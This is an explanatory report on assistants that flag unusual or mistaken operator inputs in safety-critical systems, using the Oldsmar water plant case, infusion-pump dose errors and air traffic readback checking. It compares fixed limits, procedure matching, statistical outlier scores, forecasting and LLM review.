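# AI assistants that warn operators about unusual or mistaken inputs in safety-critical systems

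## What does an assistant that checks operators' inputs do?

A checking assistant is software that examines what an operator enters into a safety-critical system (one whose failure can kill people or badly damage property or the environment) and warns the operator when an entry looks unusual or mistaken, but leaves the decision to them. "Operator" here means anyone who controls the system, such as an air traffic controller, train dispatcher, pilot, plant operator or clinician. "Input" means the commands, settings, orders and spoken instructions they give. The software ranges from simple statistical checks that pick out odd values to large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can read notes or transcripts and comment on them.

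### The Oldsmar water plant

One example of an unusual input comes from the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, which has about 15,000 customers. At 1:30 p.m. on 5 February 2021, the plant's setting for sodium hydroxide went from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, controls the acidity of the water and burns tissue at high concentrations. An operator saw the number change on the screen and restored the old value. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the operator had already seen the cursor move at 8:00 that morning but thought little of it, because supervisors often checked the system remotely.

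Three days later, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced an unlawful intrusion by an unknown suspect (*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). For two years, the case served as a standard example of an attack on infrastructure. Then Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that it had been a "non-event" (Route Fifty, *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*, 2023). He said that the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside, and that the employee who caught the change had probably caused it himself by "banging on his keyboard" (CyberScoop, *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*).

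The FBI's Tampa office itself said only that the investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion, according to Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), and the sheriff's office told the same newspaper that its case was still open. The advisory on the incident from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, now includes the FBI's finding but still attributes the incident to unidentified intruders a few lines earlier. So there is little public evidence of an attack, and the evidence that an employee made a mistake is mostly one official's account of what the FBI told him.

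Four days after the event, WaterISAC, the water industry's clearinghouse for security information, published *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021). It suggested that somebody may have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and accidentally left the old zeros in place. This explanation fits rather well, since 111 followed by the two leftover zeros of 100 reads 11100.

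An input can be unusual, mistaken or malicious, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is unusual if it differs from what operators normally enter in that situation, mistaken if it is wrong for the situation, and malicious if the person entering it intends harm. A plant with odd groundwater may need an unusual dose that is correct, and a dose of 110 may be mistaken on a day that calls for 90 without looking unusual. Software can measure fairly directly how unusual an input is, but it has to infer whether it is mistaken, and it can't tell from the number 11,100 alone whether an intruder or a tired employee typed it.

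How much a warning can help depends on why the input is wrong. An operator who has left two extra zeros in a field needs only a prompt to look again. An intruder would dismiss the same prompt, so a warning helps against malice only if it also reaches someone else. Assistants that check inputs mostly address honest mistakes.

### Alarms, interlocks and advisers

Control rooms already have several kinds of protection that resemble a checking assistant. The most familiar is the process alarm, a signal about the state of the plant, vehicle or patient. Oldsmar had such alarms, and Braithwaite said at the time that the extra lye would have set off those for pH, the measure of acidity, early enough for staff to correct it, as ASCE reported in *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Officials estimated that the change would have taken 24 to 36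 hours to affect the drinking supply. A check on the input could respond when the number is entered, before any lye moves, whereas a pH alarm responds only once the lye is in the water. The difference may matter little in a water plant, where staff have hours to act, but there may be no such interval with an injected drug or a train's route.

An interlock makes a forbidden input impossible. Wiener's *Intervention Strategies*, a report on human error in aviation, describes one from the Convair airliners of the late 1940s. Parked aircraft need a lock on their control surfaces to prevent gust damage, and crews kept trying to take off with the lock on, despite red ribbons and checklist items. The Convair's designers put a small triangular block on the lock's handle, just ahead of the throttle levers. While the lock was on, the block stopped the throttles before the engines could get close to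 take-off power.

That worked because no flight ever needs take-off power with locked controls. A fixed rule is harder to set for lye. Idaho National Laboratory explains that Oldsmar's control system let operators choose from a wide range of settings because the groundwater is brackish and its chemistry varies. The range didn't have to reach 11,100, though, and Control Global's *A tale of two cities water attacks*, a commentary that treats the event as a typing error, criticizes the program for accepting a value far beyond what the equipment could handle. CISA recommends physical limits, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Interlocks suit inputs that are never right, but a larger group of inputs are seldom right, and checking assistants suit these better because a flat prohibition would eventually block something necessary.

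The third related kind of system is an adviser, which recommends an action before the operator has chosen one. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term "prescriptive modeling" for this sort of software. A checking assistant waits until the operator has made a judgement, then compares the resulting input with what it has learned or with its rules. In principle this keeps the operator's judgement separate from the software's, whereas an adviser might merge the two, though people can also come to rely on a checker and look less carefully themselves.

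### From a log entry to a hold

Designers have to decide how much the software should interfere when an input looks wrong. The table lists the main options, from mildest to most intrusive.

| Response | What happens to a suspect setting | Cost if the setting was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent log entry | It takes effect; the software records it for later review | None at the time |
| Passive flag | It takes effect; a colour or a short note appears beside it | A glance |
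| Required confirmation | It waits until the operator confirms it | A few seconds and some irritation |
| Hold | It waits until the operator gives a reason, or a second person releases it | A delay, which may do harm of its own |

An assistant can run on live inputs and log its warnings without showing them to operators, which engineers call shadow mode. The log can't prevent errors at the time, but it lets a hospital or utility measure how often the assistant would have been right before operators start seeing its warnings. A passive flag works only if the operator notices it. Operators notice a required confirmation, at least at first, but someone who confirms fifty correct entries in a shift will probably confirm the next one without reading it.

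A hold is similar to an interlock, except that the operator or a colleague can override it and push the input through, so people still make the decision. If nobody can override it, the software has taken over the decision and is no longer a checking assistant as this report uses the term.

How strongly the assistant should respond depends on how soon a wrong input would do damage and how soon a delay would. Holding a new lye setting for ten minutes at the Oldsmar water plant would have done almost no harm, but an air traffic controller turning one aircraft away from another can't wait that long.

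### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The inputs such software might catch are usually classified using terms from two psychologists. Donald Norman divided errors into slips and mistakes, and James Reason added lapses and treated deliberate violations as a separate category. *Human operator response to error-likely situations in complex engineering systems*, a study in which people ran a simulated plant, makes Norman's distinction in plainer words, between errors of action and errors of intention.

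A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do, such as typing 400 when they want a flow of 40 litres a minute. Slips suit a checker best, because the operator knows the right answer and will usually see the problem on a second look, and because a slipped key often produces a number far from anything plausible. Early software sensibly concentrated on slips. For example, *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems* describes a program that compared pilots' actions with a script of the correct sequence and dealt mainly with slips during checklists. Slips close to the intended value are harder to catch, because a checker sensitive enough to question 44 typed for 40 would give more warnings than operators would tolerate.

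A lapse is a failure of memory. For example, an operator closes a valve for maintenance, takes a phone call and forgets to reopen it. The error is a missing input, so there is nothing for the assistant to examine. It can detect the lapse only if it has the procedure and a deadline for the next step, which makes it harder to design than a check on values.

A mistake is an intended action based on a wrong judgement. Suppose a faulty probe shows that the water is too acidic, and the operator raises the lye from 100 to 130. The operator intended this entry, and it is within the normal range and consistent with the display. A checker that uses the same probe will accept it. To catch the error, the checker needs information that the operator lacked or overlooked, such as a second probe or the laboratory's morning sample. Even then, the operator is harder to persuade because they believe the action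 is right.

A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, as when an operator bypasses a low-level cut-out to finish a batch before the shift ends. Software can detect this easily if the rule is explicit, but the operator already knows about the breach, so a warning corrects no misunderstanding. It may still make the operator hesitate, or it may create a record for a supervisor. Some violations are also sensible responses to a bad rule, and the software cannot distinguish these from the rest.

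A checking assistant should therefore do best on gross slips and worst on plausible mistakes. This limits its usefulness, because colleagues and the operators themselves are also most likely to notice gross slips, as somebody did at Oldsmar.

### How many accidents does human error cause?

Papers in this field often open with the large percentage of accidents attributed to human error. Gursel and colleagues collect several figures from earlier work: human error accounts for 75% of accidents in aviation, 75 to 96% of casualties at sea, 80% in the process industries, 70% in oil and gas and 90% in nuclear plants. *Minimizing human-machine interface failures in high risk systems* (Sudano, 1994) gives 60 to 80% for failures of complex systems and up to 96% for simple ones.

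These figures depend heavily on what counts as an "error" and a "cause", and Gursel and colleagues acknowledge that they vary with definition and method. One estimate in their survey attributes 20 to 30% of system failures across all industries to human actions. Another gives 70 to 90% for accidents in aircraft, ships and nuclear plants, but it includes indirect consequences of error. The explanation given for the nuclear figure is that error aggravated the ten leading accidents in recent history, which is different from starting them. Some definitions also include what safety researchers call latent conditions, such as poor management decisions that lie dormant for years, and with a definition that broad it is hard to think of an accident that doesn't involve human error.

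*Perspectives on Human Error* raises a deeper objection, that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the accident. If an employee mistyped at Oldsmar, one investigator might attribute the event to operator error, while another might ask why the software accepted a hundredfold increase without requiring confirmation and attribute the same event to a design fault. Wiener sides with the second investigator and quotes Norman's view that poor system design induces most such errors.

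The percentages are also a poor guide to how many accidents checking assistants could prevent, because they count all accidents involving human error, including failures of maintenance, supervision and attention. Only some of those accidents involved a wrong input, and software could have flagged only some of those inputs beforehand. A figure of 80% is therefore a very loose upper limit on the share of accidents that input checking could prevent, and it cannot be used to estimate the share that checking does prevent.

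### From scripts to language models

Simple checks on operators are much older than AI assistants. Wiener recounts how cockpits acquired the altitude alerter. Crews used to have to remember their assigned altitude. Manufacturers first added a small window where crews could enter it as a reminder, then added a tone or light to signal that the aircraft was approaching that altitude. The alerter is useful because pilots enter the altitude they intend to fly, but if they enter the wrong one, the alert will be for the wrong altitude.

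After a 1987 crash at Detroit, in which the crew took off without extending the flaps and slats (wing surfaces that add lift at low speed), Wiener also proposed six lines of defence against error. Warning devices come fourth, after the crew's procedures, their colleagues' vigilance and incidental cues such as odd noises. People outside the cockpit come fifth, and machines that act on their own come last. The Detroit aircraft had a device that should have warned the crew that the flaps were not extended, but it did not sound, and investigators never established why.

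In the 1980s Rouse and Morris, two researchers on human-machine systems, proposed the more general idea of an interface that tolerates human error. Beka Be Nguema, Kolski and colleagues later built a laboratory version with three parts, described in *Design of a human-error-tolerant interface using fuzzy logic* (2000). The first part translates the operator's commands into data. The second compares this data with a model of what operators can do in each situation and a model of what they ought to do. It can also correct an action that it classifies as wrong, which a checking assistant would not do. The third displays the process and explains the diagnosis to the operator.

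The team had to collect errors before writing the rules. They asked 44 university students to keep the water leaving a simulated cooling system between 20 and 30°C, and had 28 of them do it again while sorting pentagons by size on the same screen. Some students misjudged the edge of the permitted range and overshot it slightly. The team acknowledges that nobody can design such an interface without knowing the likely errors in advance, and that it will not help in a situation that is new to both the software and the operator.

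Other groups worked on inferring the operator's intentions. A departure from the plan may be an error or a change of mind, and a checker that cannot distinguish the two will annoy people. Greenberg (1989), in *Distributed error monitoring*, sketched a monitor for teams of operators that would hold separate models of intent, tasks, consequences and typical forms of error. In Germany, Wittig and Onken (1993) pursued the same aim for pilots in *Inferring Pilot Intent and Error as a Basis for Electronic Crew Assistance*. This line of research produced CASSY, the Cockpit Assistant System, which its developers tested in simulators and in flight on an experimental aircraft. A report for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) judged the system feasible if reliable speech recognition and a digital link to air traffic control became available. The condition makes sense because controllers give their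 instructions by voice, and software that cannot process those instructions has no record of what the crew has agreed to do.

Skidmore, Zenyuh and colleagues, in *Dual use applications of hazard monitoring*, avoided the problem of intent. Their Hazard Monitor looked for dangerous situations and helped the operator recover, without trying to prevent the errors that caused them. The ideas also spread beyond aviation. *Abnormal Situation Management* describes a $16.6 million programme in which Honeywell and its partners set out to adapt the US military's pilot assistants to industrial control rooms.

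All of these systems needed experts to write down what correct operation looks like. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly let software learn this from records. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* cites a 2020 deep-learning system that checks whether nuclear operators follow emergency procedures, and a 2024 test of ChatGPT on 545 published cases of diagnostic error. LLMs widen the range of inputs that software can examine. A rule can test the number in a dose field, but the assistants of the 1990s could scarcely use ordinary language, such as a doctor's note or a controller's spoken clearance.

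## How can software tell that an input is probably wrong?

A program has to check an operator's input by comparing it with something else, because it can't directly observe what the operator meant or what the situation requires. The six main options are fixed limits, a written procedure, past inputs in similar situations, a forecast of the input's consequences, a second record of the same instruction, and an LLM's assessment of the whole case.

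To compare them, suppose operators set the flow of cooling water to a machine in whole litres per minute. In normal operation, correct settings average 40 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5, so about 95% of them lie between 30 and 50. One day an operator means 40 and types 400. On another day the right setting is 40, but the operator enters 48 after reading the figure for a different machine. On a third day the machine overheats and the operator correctly enters 70. A perfect assistant would warn about the 400 and the 48 and accept the 70.

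### Fixed limits

In this method, an engineer or pharmacist sets the lowest and highest acceptable value for each field, and the software warns about any entry outside that range. Limits of 20 and 100 would catch the 400 and accept the 70, but they would also accept the 48. The check uses only the entry and the two limits and takes almost no time, and the operator can easily see why a warning appeared.

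Limits work best against large slips, which are common in some settings. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, use the term "out by 10" for errors that make a number at least ten times too large or too small. They describe a patient whose infusion pump should have delivered a drug at 6.8 millilitres an hour but ran at 68. The patient died the next day. The pump's decimal point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily believe they had pressed it when the pump had registered nothing. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* identifies six decimal errors in 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, five of which made the infusion rate ten times too high.

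In one of these cases, a pump that should have delivered norepinephrine at 0.03 millilitres an hour delivered 0.3. That is still a tiny rate, so a general limit for the pump would not catch it. The limit has to be specific to the drug, and preferably to the patient's weight and the strength of the solution, so somebody must write and maintain a great many limits. Sometimes there is no good source for them. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues point out in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (2021) that a drug's label may give no dose for children. Stricter limits don't necessarily help. Narrowing the range for the cooling water to between 30 and 50 would still miss the 48 and would also raise a false alarm about the 70.

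A related rule tests whether the entry is a properly formed number. Some devices don't check this. Thimbleby and Cairns found an infusion pump that would read 1.2.3 as 1.3 without a warning. They simulated typing slips for every number from 0.01 to 99.99 and estimated that blocking malformed numbers would prevent between a third and a little over half of out-by-10 errors, depending on how often a slip ends the entry early. The estimate relies on assumed slip rates because no people took part. The rule also can't catch a mistaken entry like 68, which is well formed.

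### Comparison with a written procedure

If the work follows a procedure, software can check whether the input matches the step the operator should be carrying out. *Human Performance Detection Using Operator Action Log of Nuclear Power Plant* (2023) describes a method for this, using the start-up of a system that removes leftover heat from a reactor. The procedure applies only if the coolant is at 160–180°C and 23–27 bar and at least two main pumps are running.

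The method divides each step into a condition, an action and an objective. It then resolves vague wording: an instruction to start the second of two pumps becomes "start pump 002" if pump 001 is already running. Each action receives a code, so the software can compare the operator's log with the procedure line by line. Because a procedure may allow several routes to the same result, the software calculates how well the log fits each route:

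C = 1 − D/A

A is the number of actions in the sequence and D is the number that deviate from the route. In the worked example, C is 90% for one route and 85% for another. The software therefore compares the log with the 90% route and finds two redundant actions.

The log contains only commands, so the method can't detect skipped steps that called for observing or confirming something. It also can't determine whether the procedure was the right one. The paper separates compliance with the procedure from the effect on the plant, because an operator can follow every step and still get a bad result in conditions that the procedure's writers didn't foresee. The method was designed for reviewing logs after the event, perhaps once a week. Warning an operator in time would be harder, because the software would have to match an unfinished sequence that might still fit several procedures.

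If the procedure specifies a cooling water flow of 40, comparing the input with the procedure will catch a mistaken entry of 48, which no sensible limit could. This method doesn't work if the procedure says only to adjust the flow until the temperature is steady, because there is no number to compare. The software will accept an entry of 70 only if it has a record that the operator has switched to the emergency procedure.

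### Statistical outlier detection

Procedures don't cover every input, but most control systems keep records of past ones. Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018), in *Better medicine through machine learning*, describe how software can use such records: it builds a model of what is likely in a given context and flags an event that the model makes very improbable. One common way to measure this is

s = −log p(x | c)

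where x is the input, c is the context, and p(x | c) is the probability of that input in that context. The less probable the input, the higher the score s, and the assistant warns when s passes a threshold.

To build such a detector, engineers first collect past inputs and the circumstances of each. They choose which circumstances to include in c, fit a model that estimates p(x | c), and set a threshold based partly on how many warnings operators will tolerate. The software then scores each new input against the model and compares the score with the threshold.

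If the normal settings for the cooling water follow a bell curve, the score (with natural logarithms) is (x − 40)²/50 + 2.53. A threshold of 7 produces a warning for settings of 25 or lower and 55 or higher.

| Entry | Correct? | Standard deviations from 40 | Score s | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | No, the operator meant 40 | 72 | 2,595 | Error caught |
| 48 | No, the figure belongs to another machine | 1.6 | 3.8 | Miss |
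| 70 | Yes, the machine is overheating | 6 | 20.5 | False alarm |

No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the correct 70 scores much higher than the wrong 48. A threshold low enough to flag the 48 would also flag more than one in ten correct settings.

Real detectors usually consider several quantities together. Nagata and colleagues used the patient's age, weight and daily dose, with a separate model for each of 21 drugs. Each model draws a boundary around most past prescriptions and treats anything outside it as abnormal, without estimating a probability. The models flagged 27 of 31 wrong doses that pharmacists at a Japanese hospital had caught in 2019. Three of the four missed doses were within a factor of two of the permitted range. The fourth, 0.25 mg of the diuretic furosemide for a 13-year-old weighing 30 kg, was a fiftieth of the permitted minimum. The model may have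 missed it because doses can't fall below zero, so even a drastic underdose can be numerically close to ordinary small doses.

### Why a rare input may still be right

The outlier score measures how unusual an input is among past inputs, nearly all of which were correct. To judge whether the input is wrong, the software also needs to consider how likely that particular input would be if the operator had made an error. Bayes' rule combines the two:

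odds that x is wrong = odds that any input is wrong × p(x | error, c) / p(x | correct, c)

Outlier detection considers only how common a value is among correct inputs, which is the bottom of the fraction. The top, how common the value is among errors, also matters because errors have patterns. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists five basic kinds of typing slip: substituting, inserting, deleting, replicating or transposing characters. Replicating or deleting a zero can change a number tenfold, so values ten times too large are fairly common among errors, even if they almost never occur among correct inputs.

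Spelling correctors use the same reasoning. *An improved Bayesian TRIE based model for SMS text normalization* (2020) ranks the words a writer might have meant by multiplying how common each word is by how likely someone who meant it would be to type what appeared. *BayesWipe* (2015), a system for cleaning databases, also uses separate models for typing errors and normal data.

The bell curve for the cooling water makes a setting of 70 look almost impossible because it leaves out emergencies. Suppose that one correct setting in 500 comes from an abnormal situation, in which any value from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Settings of 4 and 70 then each have a probability of 0.00002 among correct entries, and both score 10.8. Suppose also that one entry in 200 is wrong, and that operators quite often drop the last digit. Dropping it turns any number in the forties into a 4, so one wrong entry in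 ten might be a 4, while only one in a thousand is a 70.

- For an entry of 4, the odds are 1/199 × 0.1/0.00002, or about 25 to 1 that it is wrong.
- For an entry of 70, the odds are 1/199 × 0.001/0.00002, or about 4 to 1 that it is right.

So two inputs with the same outlier score can warrant opposite treatment. But the comparison doesn't help software flag the 48, because that value is common among correct settings and no especially frequent slip produces it. Its odds of being wrong therefore stay close to those of any other entry.

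Designers can program the software to look for known types of error. *Systemic Causes of In-Hospital Intravenous Medication Errors* describes several confusions behind wrong pump settings, such as entering 20 minutes for 20 hours, entering 5 millilitres for 5 milligrams, or confusing the rates of two drugs. A checking assistant could undo each confusion and check whether the result is an ordinary setting. It could also check for an extra zero. If an operator enters 400 and 40 would be an ordinary setting, the warning could suggest 40.

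*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence on how closely rarity and error are related in practice. The study used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to detect unusual decisions about drugs and laboratory tests. Its basic score was 1 − P(action | patient's state), so less probable actions scored higher. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, with three physicians assigned to each, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three said it was. This is a looser test than whether the decision was wrong.

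Physicians found 25% of the alerts with the lowest outlier scores useful, compared with 66% of those with the highest. A randomly chosen useful alert has a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rarity is therefore a real but fairly weak sign that something needs attention, at least in this hospital.

### Context

The assistant gave a false alarm about the 70 because the context c didn't include the emergency. Suppose the assistant receives a signal that the machine is overheating, and that correct settings in that state average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The score for 70 falls to 3.2, so the assistant doesn't warn the operator. The score for 40 rises to 7.7, so the assistant would warn an operator who entered the usual setting.

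Missing context caused some of the false alerts in the study by Hauskrecht and colleagues. The software recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who had undergone heart surgery two days earlier and would normally have received it. But the patient was back in surgery for persistent bleeding, which heparin could make worse. Only the doctors' progress notes recorded this, and the software didn't use them. Other false alerts occurred because doctors had chosen a less common alternative drug or were switching a patient from one drug to another.

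Combinations of features can matter more than any single feature. *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) tested several models on orders that clinicians had later withdrawn as erroneous. Logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each feature separately, was the least accurate. The better models could find combinations of drug and dose, such as low doses of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. Clinicians withdrew low-dose naloxone orders unusually often, which suggests that the low-dose option was easy to choose by accident, rather than that naloxone orders in general were error-prone.

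Including every available circumstance leaves too few past cases for comparison. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 possible contexts, and rare emergencies will have hardly any examples in most of them. Hauskrecht and colleagues had 9,282 features describing each patient's state, organized in groups such as those about platelet counts, but they built the model for each action from at most 15 groups.

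### The lack of reliable examples

Estimating p(x | error, c) and testing an assistant both require examples of inputs that someone has labelled right or wrong. These examples are hard to obtain because most inputs are correct and operators do not notice or report every error.

King and colleagues had an unusually large collection of orders marked as errors. Clinicians at a Chicago hospital could mark an order as an error and void it, and over six years they voided 28,695 of about 5.8 million orders, or 0.5%. Earlier chart reviews had found that only 60 to 80% of voided orders were true errors. Clinicians also left an unknown number of errors unmarked, and a model that correctly flagged one of these would have appeared to give a false alarm. When the researchers set their best model so that one in ten of the orders it flagged had been voided, it found only about 20% of all voided orders.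 They judged that this would produce too many false alarms for everyday use.

Equipment logs may not show what happened either. Thimbleby and Cairns explain that many medical devices record the number the device registered but not the keys the person pressed. Conceivably, the nurse whose pump ran at 68 typed 6.8 correctly and the device misread it.

Researchers sometimes make artificial errors to get around the shortage of real ones. Nagata and colleagues took real prescriptions and changed the doses to twice the permitted maximum or a tenth of the minimum. Their models detected 96% of the overdoses and 79% of the underdoses, and on average 98% or more of the prescriptions they flagged contained artificial errors. But half of the prescriptions in each test were artificial errors, while pharmacists had found dose errors in no more than 0.44% of real prescriptions for any of the drugs. A much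 larger share of warnings would therefore be false in a working hospital. Detection rates also depend on how obvious researchers make the artificial errors.

Expert judgement is another source of labels, but experts disagree. In the study by Hauskrecht and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on an alert's usefulness between 59 and 80% of the time, depending on the pair.

A model trained on past inputs also treats common practice as correct. At the hospital where Nagata and colleagues worked, doctors often prescribed phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy drug, outside the standard range, especially for young children, while monitoring its level in the blood. Doses exceeded the usual maximum in 9.6% of prescriptions for phenobarbital powder. The model for that drug caught only 70% of artificial overdoses, while the models for the other drugs each caught more than 82%.

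The high doses in that case were deliberate and supervised, but a model would learn a harmful practice in the same way. Saria and colleagues warn that algorithms can reproduce past decisions, including biases about race and sex. An outlier detector might then accept a bad decision because it is common and warn when a clinician departs from it.

### Predicting the consequences

Software can also predict what an input will do instead of comparing it with earlier inputs. It starts a simulation from the current state of the plant or traffic, applies the proposed input, and runs the simulation faster than real time. If the simulation crosses a safety limit, the assistant warns the operator before the real system crosses it. If a full simulator is too slow, engineers can train a simpler model to approximate its results.

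A single formula is enough to check the cooling water flow. The water warms by about 14.3 × heat/flow degrees Celsius as it passes through the machine, with heat in kilowatts and flow in litres per minute. Suppose the machine normally produces 56 kilowatts and the water should warm by 15 to 25 degrees. At a flow of 40 it warms by 20 degrees, but at 400 it warms by only 2, so the assistant warns about an input of 400. During the emergency the machine produces 98 kilowatts. A flow of 70 then warms the water by 20 degrees and needs no warning, whereas leaving the flow at 40 would warm it by 35 degrees, which is above the range.

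The mistaken flow of 48 gives a forecast of about 17 degrees, so the assistant misses it. This miss may matter less than the earlier ones, because the forecast also indicates that the flow will do little harm. But the forecast depends on the model and on the sensors, which can mislead the software as well as the operator. Forecasts are also less reliable in conditions unlike those the model was built for, including many emergencies.

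The software also has to assume something about what the operator will do next. An air traffic controller might let an aircraft climb toward another one, intending to turn it away a minute later. Software that assumes no further instructions will forecast a conflict and warn the controller about a sound plan. A very short forecast avoids some of these false alarms but leaves less time to correct a real error.

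### Comparing two records of the same instruction

Sometimes an operator gives the same instruction twice, as when an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain altitude and also enters that altitude into a computer. The assistant converts the speech to text, extracts the aircraft's call sign and the altitude, finds the matching entry, and warns if the two altitudes differ. This check needs no history of normal inputs, so it can catch an error that looks ordinary, such as an operator entering a flow of 48 after a supervisor ordered 40 by radio. It also avoids a false alarm when a supervisor orders 70 in an emergency and the operator enters 70, because the two values match.

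People have long checked numbers by repeating them. *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) mentions entering lists twice and comparing the totals. Their laboratory work suggests that people enter about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing. If two entries had independent errors at that rate, both would be wrong only about once in 800 times, and they would rarely be wrong in the same way. But errors often aren't independent. Somebody who misreads the original order will probably say and type the same wrong number, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

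The software also can't determine from a mismatch alone which record is wrong, or whether speech recognition caused the error. If speech recognition got one altitude in 50 wrong and controllers entered one in 500 wrong, about ten of every eleven mismatches would come from speech recognition. A controller may enter an altitude several seconds before or after saying it, or change the instruction in between. The software therefore has to wait long enough to match the spoken altitude to the right entry, but a long wait delays the warning.

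### Review by a language model

An LLM can use written information that a numerical model leaves out. The assistant gives the LLM the proposed input, the relevant parts of the case record and the applicable guidelines, and asks it to look for conflicts between them. The LLM returns a judgement and a reason, and ideally cites the line in the record and the passage in the guideline that support the warning, so that the operator can check them quickly.

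In the heparin case, an LLM with access to the progress notes might have found that the patient was back in surgery and withheld the alert. For the cooling water, it might find a note in the shift log that today's setting should be 40 and flag the 48, or find a report of overheating that explains the 70. No one has to define a separate variable for each of these facts beforehand.

The method fails if the relevant fact isn't in the record, or if the assistant supplies an outdated guideline. An LLM can also overlook a line in a long document, misread a number or give a convincing reason for a false objection, and it may judge the same case differently on another run. An LLM that reports 90% confidence isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. Developers still have to test it on cases with known answers before choosing a sensible threshold, so the shortage of labelled cases remains a problem.

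Running an LLM on every input may also be slow or expensive. A designer could run a cheaper outlier check first and send only suspicious inputs to the LLM, which would help remove false alarms such as the 70. But the wrong 48 would never reach the LLM, because the outlier check would not flag it.

### Warning in time

A correct warning has limited value if the input has already taken effect. The software must warn the operator early enough for them to read the warning and correct the input before harm begins. Thimbleby and colleagues note that an error need not lead to harm if people notice and repair it fast enough. King and colleagues studied a hospital where about 22% of the orders that clinicians caught and voided themselves had already reached the patient.

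Hauskrecht and colleagues built a detector that divided each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. It gave an alert only if an action was unusual both for the patient's earlier state and for their state at the end of the 24-hour period. This removes some false alarms, but an alert can arrive almost a day after the decision.

Such a delay can be acceptable for an omission. One useful alert flagged a patient whose one-week order for a thyroid medicine had run out during a longer hospital stay without anyone renewing it. But a daily check can't protect a patient from a wrong dose of epinephrine, which acts almost immediately. The researchers acknowledge that 24-hour steps are poorly suited to such drugs.

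Some checks can run while the operator is still typing. Thimbleby and Cairns built an interface that tests the number after each key and rejects a second decimal point. A check on the value has to wait until the operator finishes, since anyone entering 40 first types a 4. Fixed limits and simple outlier scores then add almost no delay, but a simulator or LLM may take several seconds, during which the assistant must either hold the input or let it take effect. The assistant can't hold a spoken instruction, because the pilot or driver hears it before the software has finished transcribing it. The warning can then only prompt the operator to issue a correction.

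## What do such assistants catch in air and rail traffic?

To catch misunderstandings, pilots repeat any spoken instruction that affects how the aircraft moves, such as a new altitude, speed or heading. The air traffic controller compares this repetition, called the readback, with the original instruction and corrects the pilot if the two differ.

Air traffic controllers don't always notice when a pilot reads an instruction back incorrectly. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* cites studies from the 1990s in which controllers of cruising aircraft noticed 90% of wrong readbacks, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%. The difference seems to depend on how many messages a controller handles in a given time. Wrong readbacks are fairly rare, with estimates ranging from one in 100 communications to one in 16. About a fifth of communication errors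 involve similar call signs on the same frequency, which can lead one crew to act on an instruction meant for another.

Papers on this subject often attribute about 80% of aviation incidents to communication problems. That figure needs the same caution as the percentages for human error. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to faulty readbacks in its abstract, but in its introduction applies it to miscommunication of any kind, as either a cause or a circumstance of the incident.

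### How software checks a readback

Software can't check a readback just by comparing words, because pilots abbreviate. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller tells British Airways flight 2000 to slow to 180 knots until four miles from a radio beacon's distance-measuring equipment (DME), then contact the tower on 118.7 megahertz. The pilot answers "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven" and adds the call sign. The readback is correct, although it shares few words with the instruction.

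The software therefore converts both transmissions to text and puts each into a standard form with a call sign, a command, a value and any condition. The first part of the instruction becomes "BAW2000, reduce, 180 knots, until 4 miles". It then pairs the instruction with the reply from the same aircraft and compares them item by item. It ignores harmless differences, such as a missing "knots", but flags "left" in place of "right". A list of the aircraft on radar helps it recognize call signs over a noisy radio.

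The software also has to keep track of the exchange between controller and pilot. After the controller gives an aircraft an instruction, the software waits for a reply and treats the readback as missing if nothing arrives within, say, 30 seconds. But the pilot may ask the controller to repeat something or request a different altitude, and the controller may already have corrected an error.

A simple version that ignored these complications classified 85 to 90% of exchanges correctly. Helmke and colleagues show that this accuracy is too low, because only about 20 in 1,000 exchanges contain a wrong readback. At 85% accuracy, the system would misclassify 150 of those 1,000 exchanges, so roughly 88% of its warnings would be false.

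### A test on recordings from Iceland

The team, which included researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested a fuller version on 7.7 hours of control-room speech that Isavia, Iceland's air navigation service, had recorded in the summer of 2020. The recordings contained about 2,200 conversations and 87 readback errors. The software analysed them afterwards, so no controller saw its warnings.

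To find out where the software went wrong, the team also gave it transcripts typed by people, and then transcripts in which people had already marked the meaning.

| What the software worked from | Errors caught, out of 87 | False alarms | Share of warnings that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human transcripts with the meaning marked | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Human transcripts | 82 | 113 | 58% |
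| Radio recordings, using written rules | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Radio recordings, using rules and a neural network | 71 | 145 | 67% |

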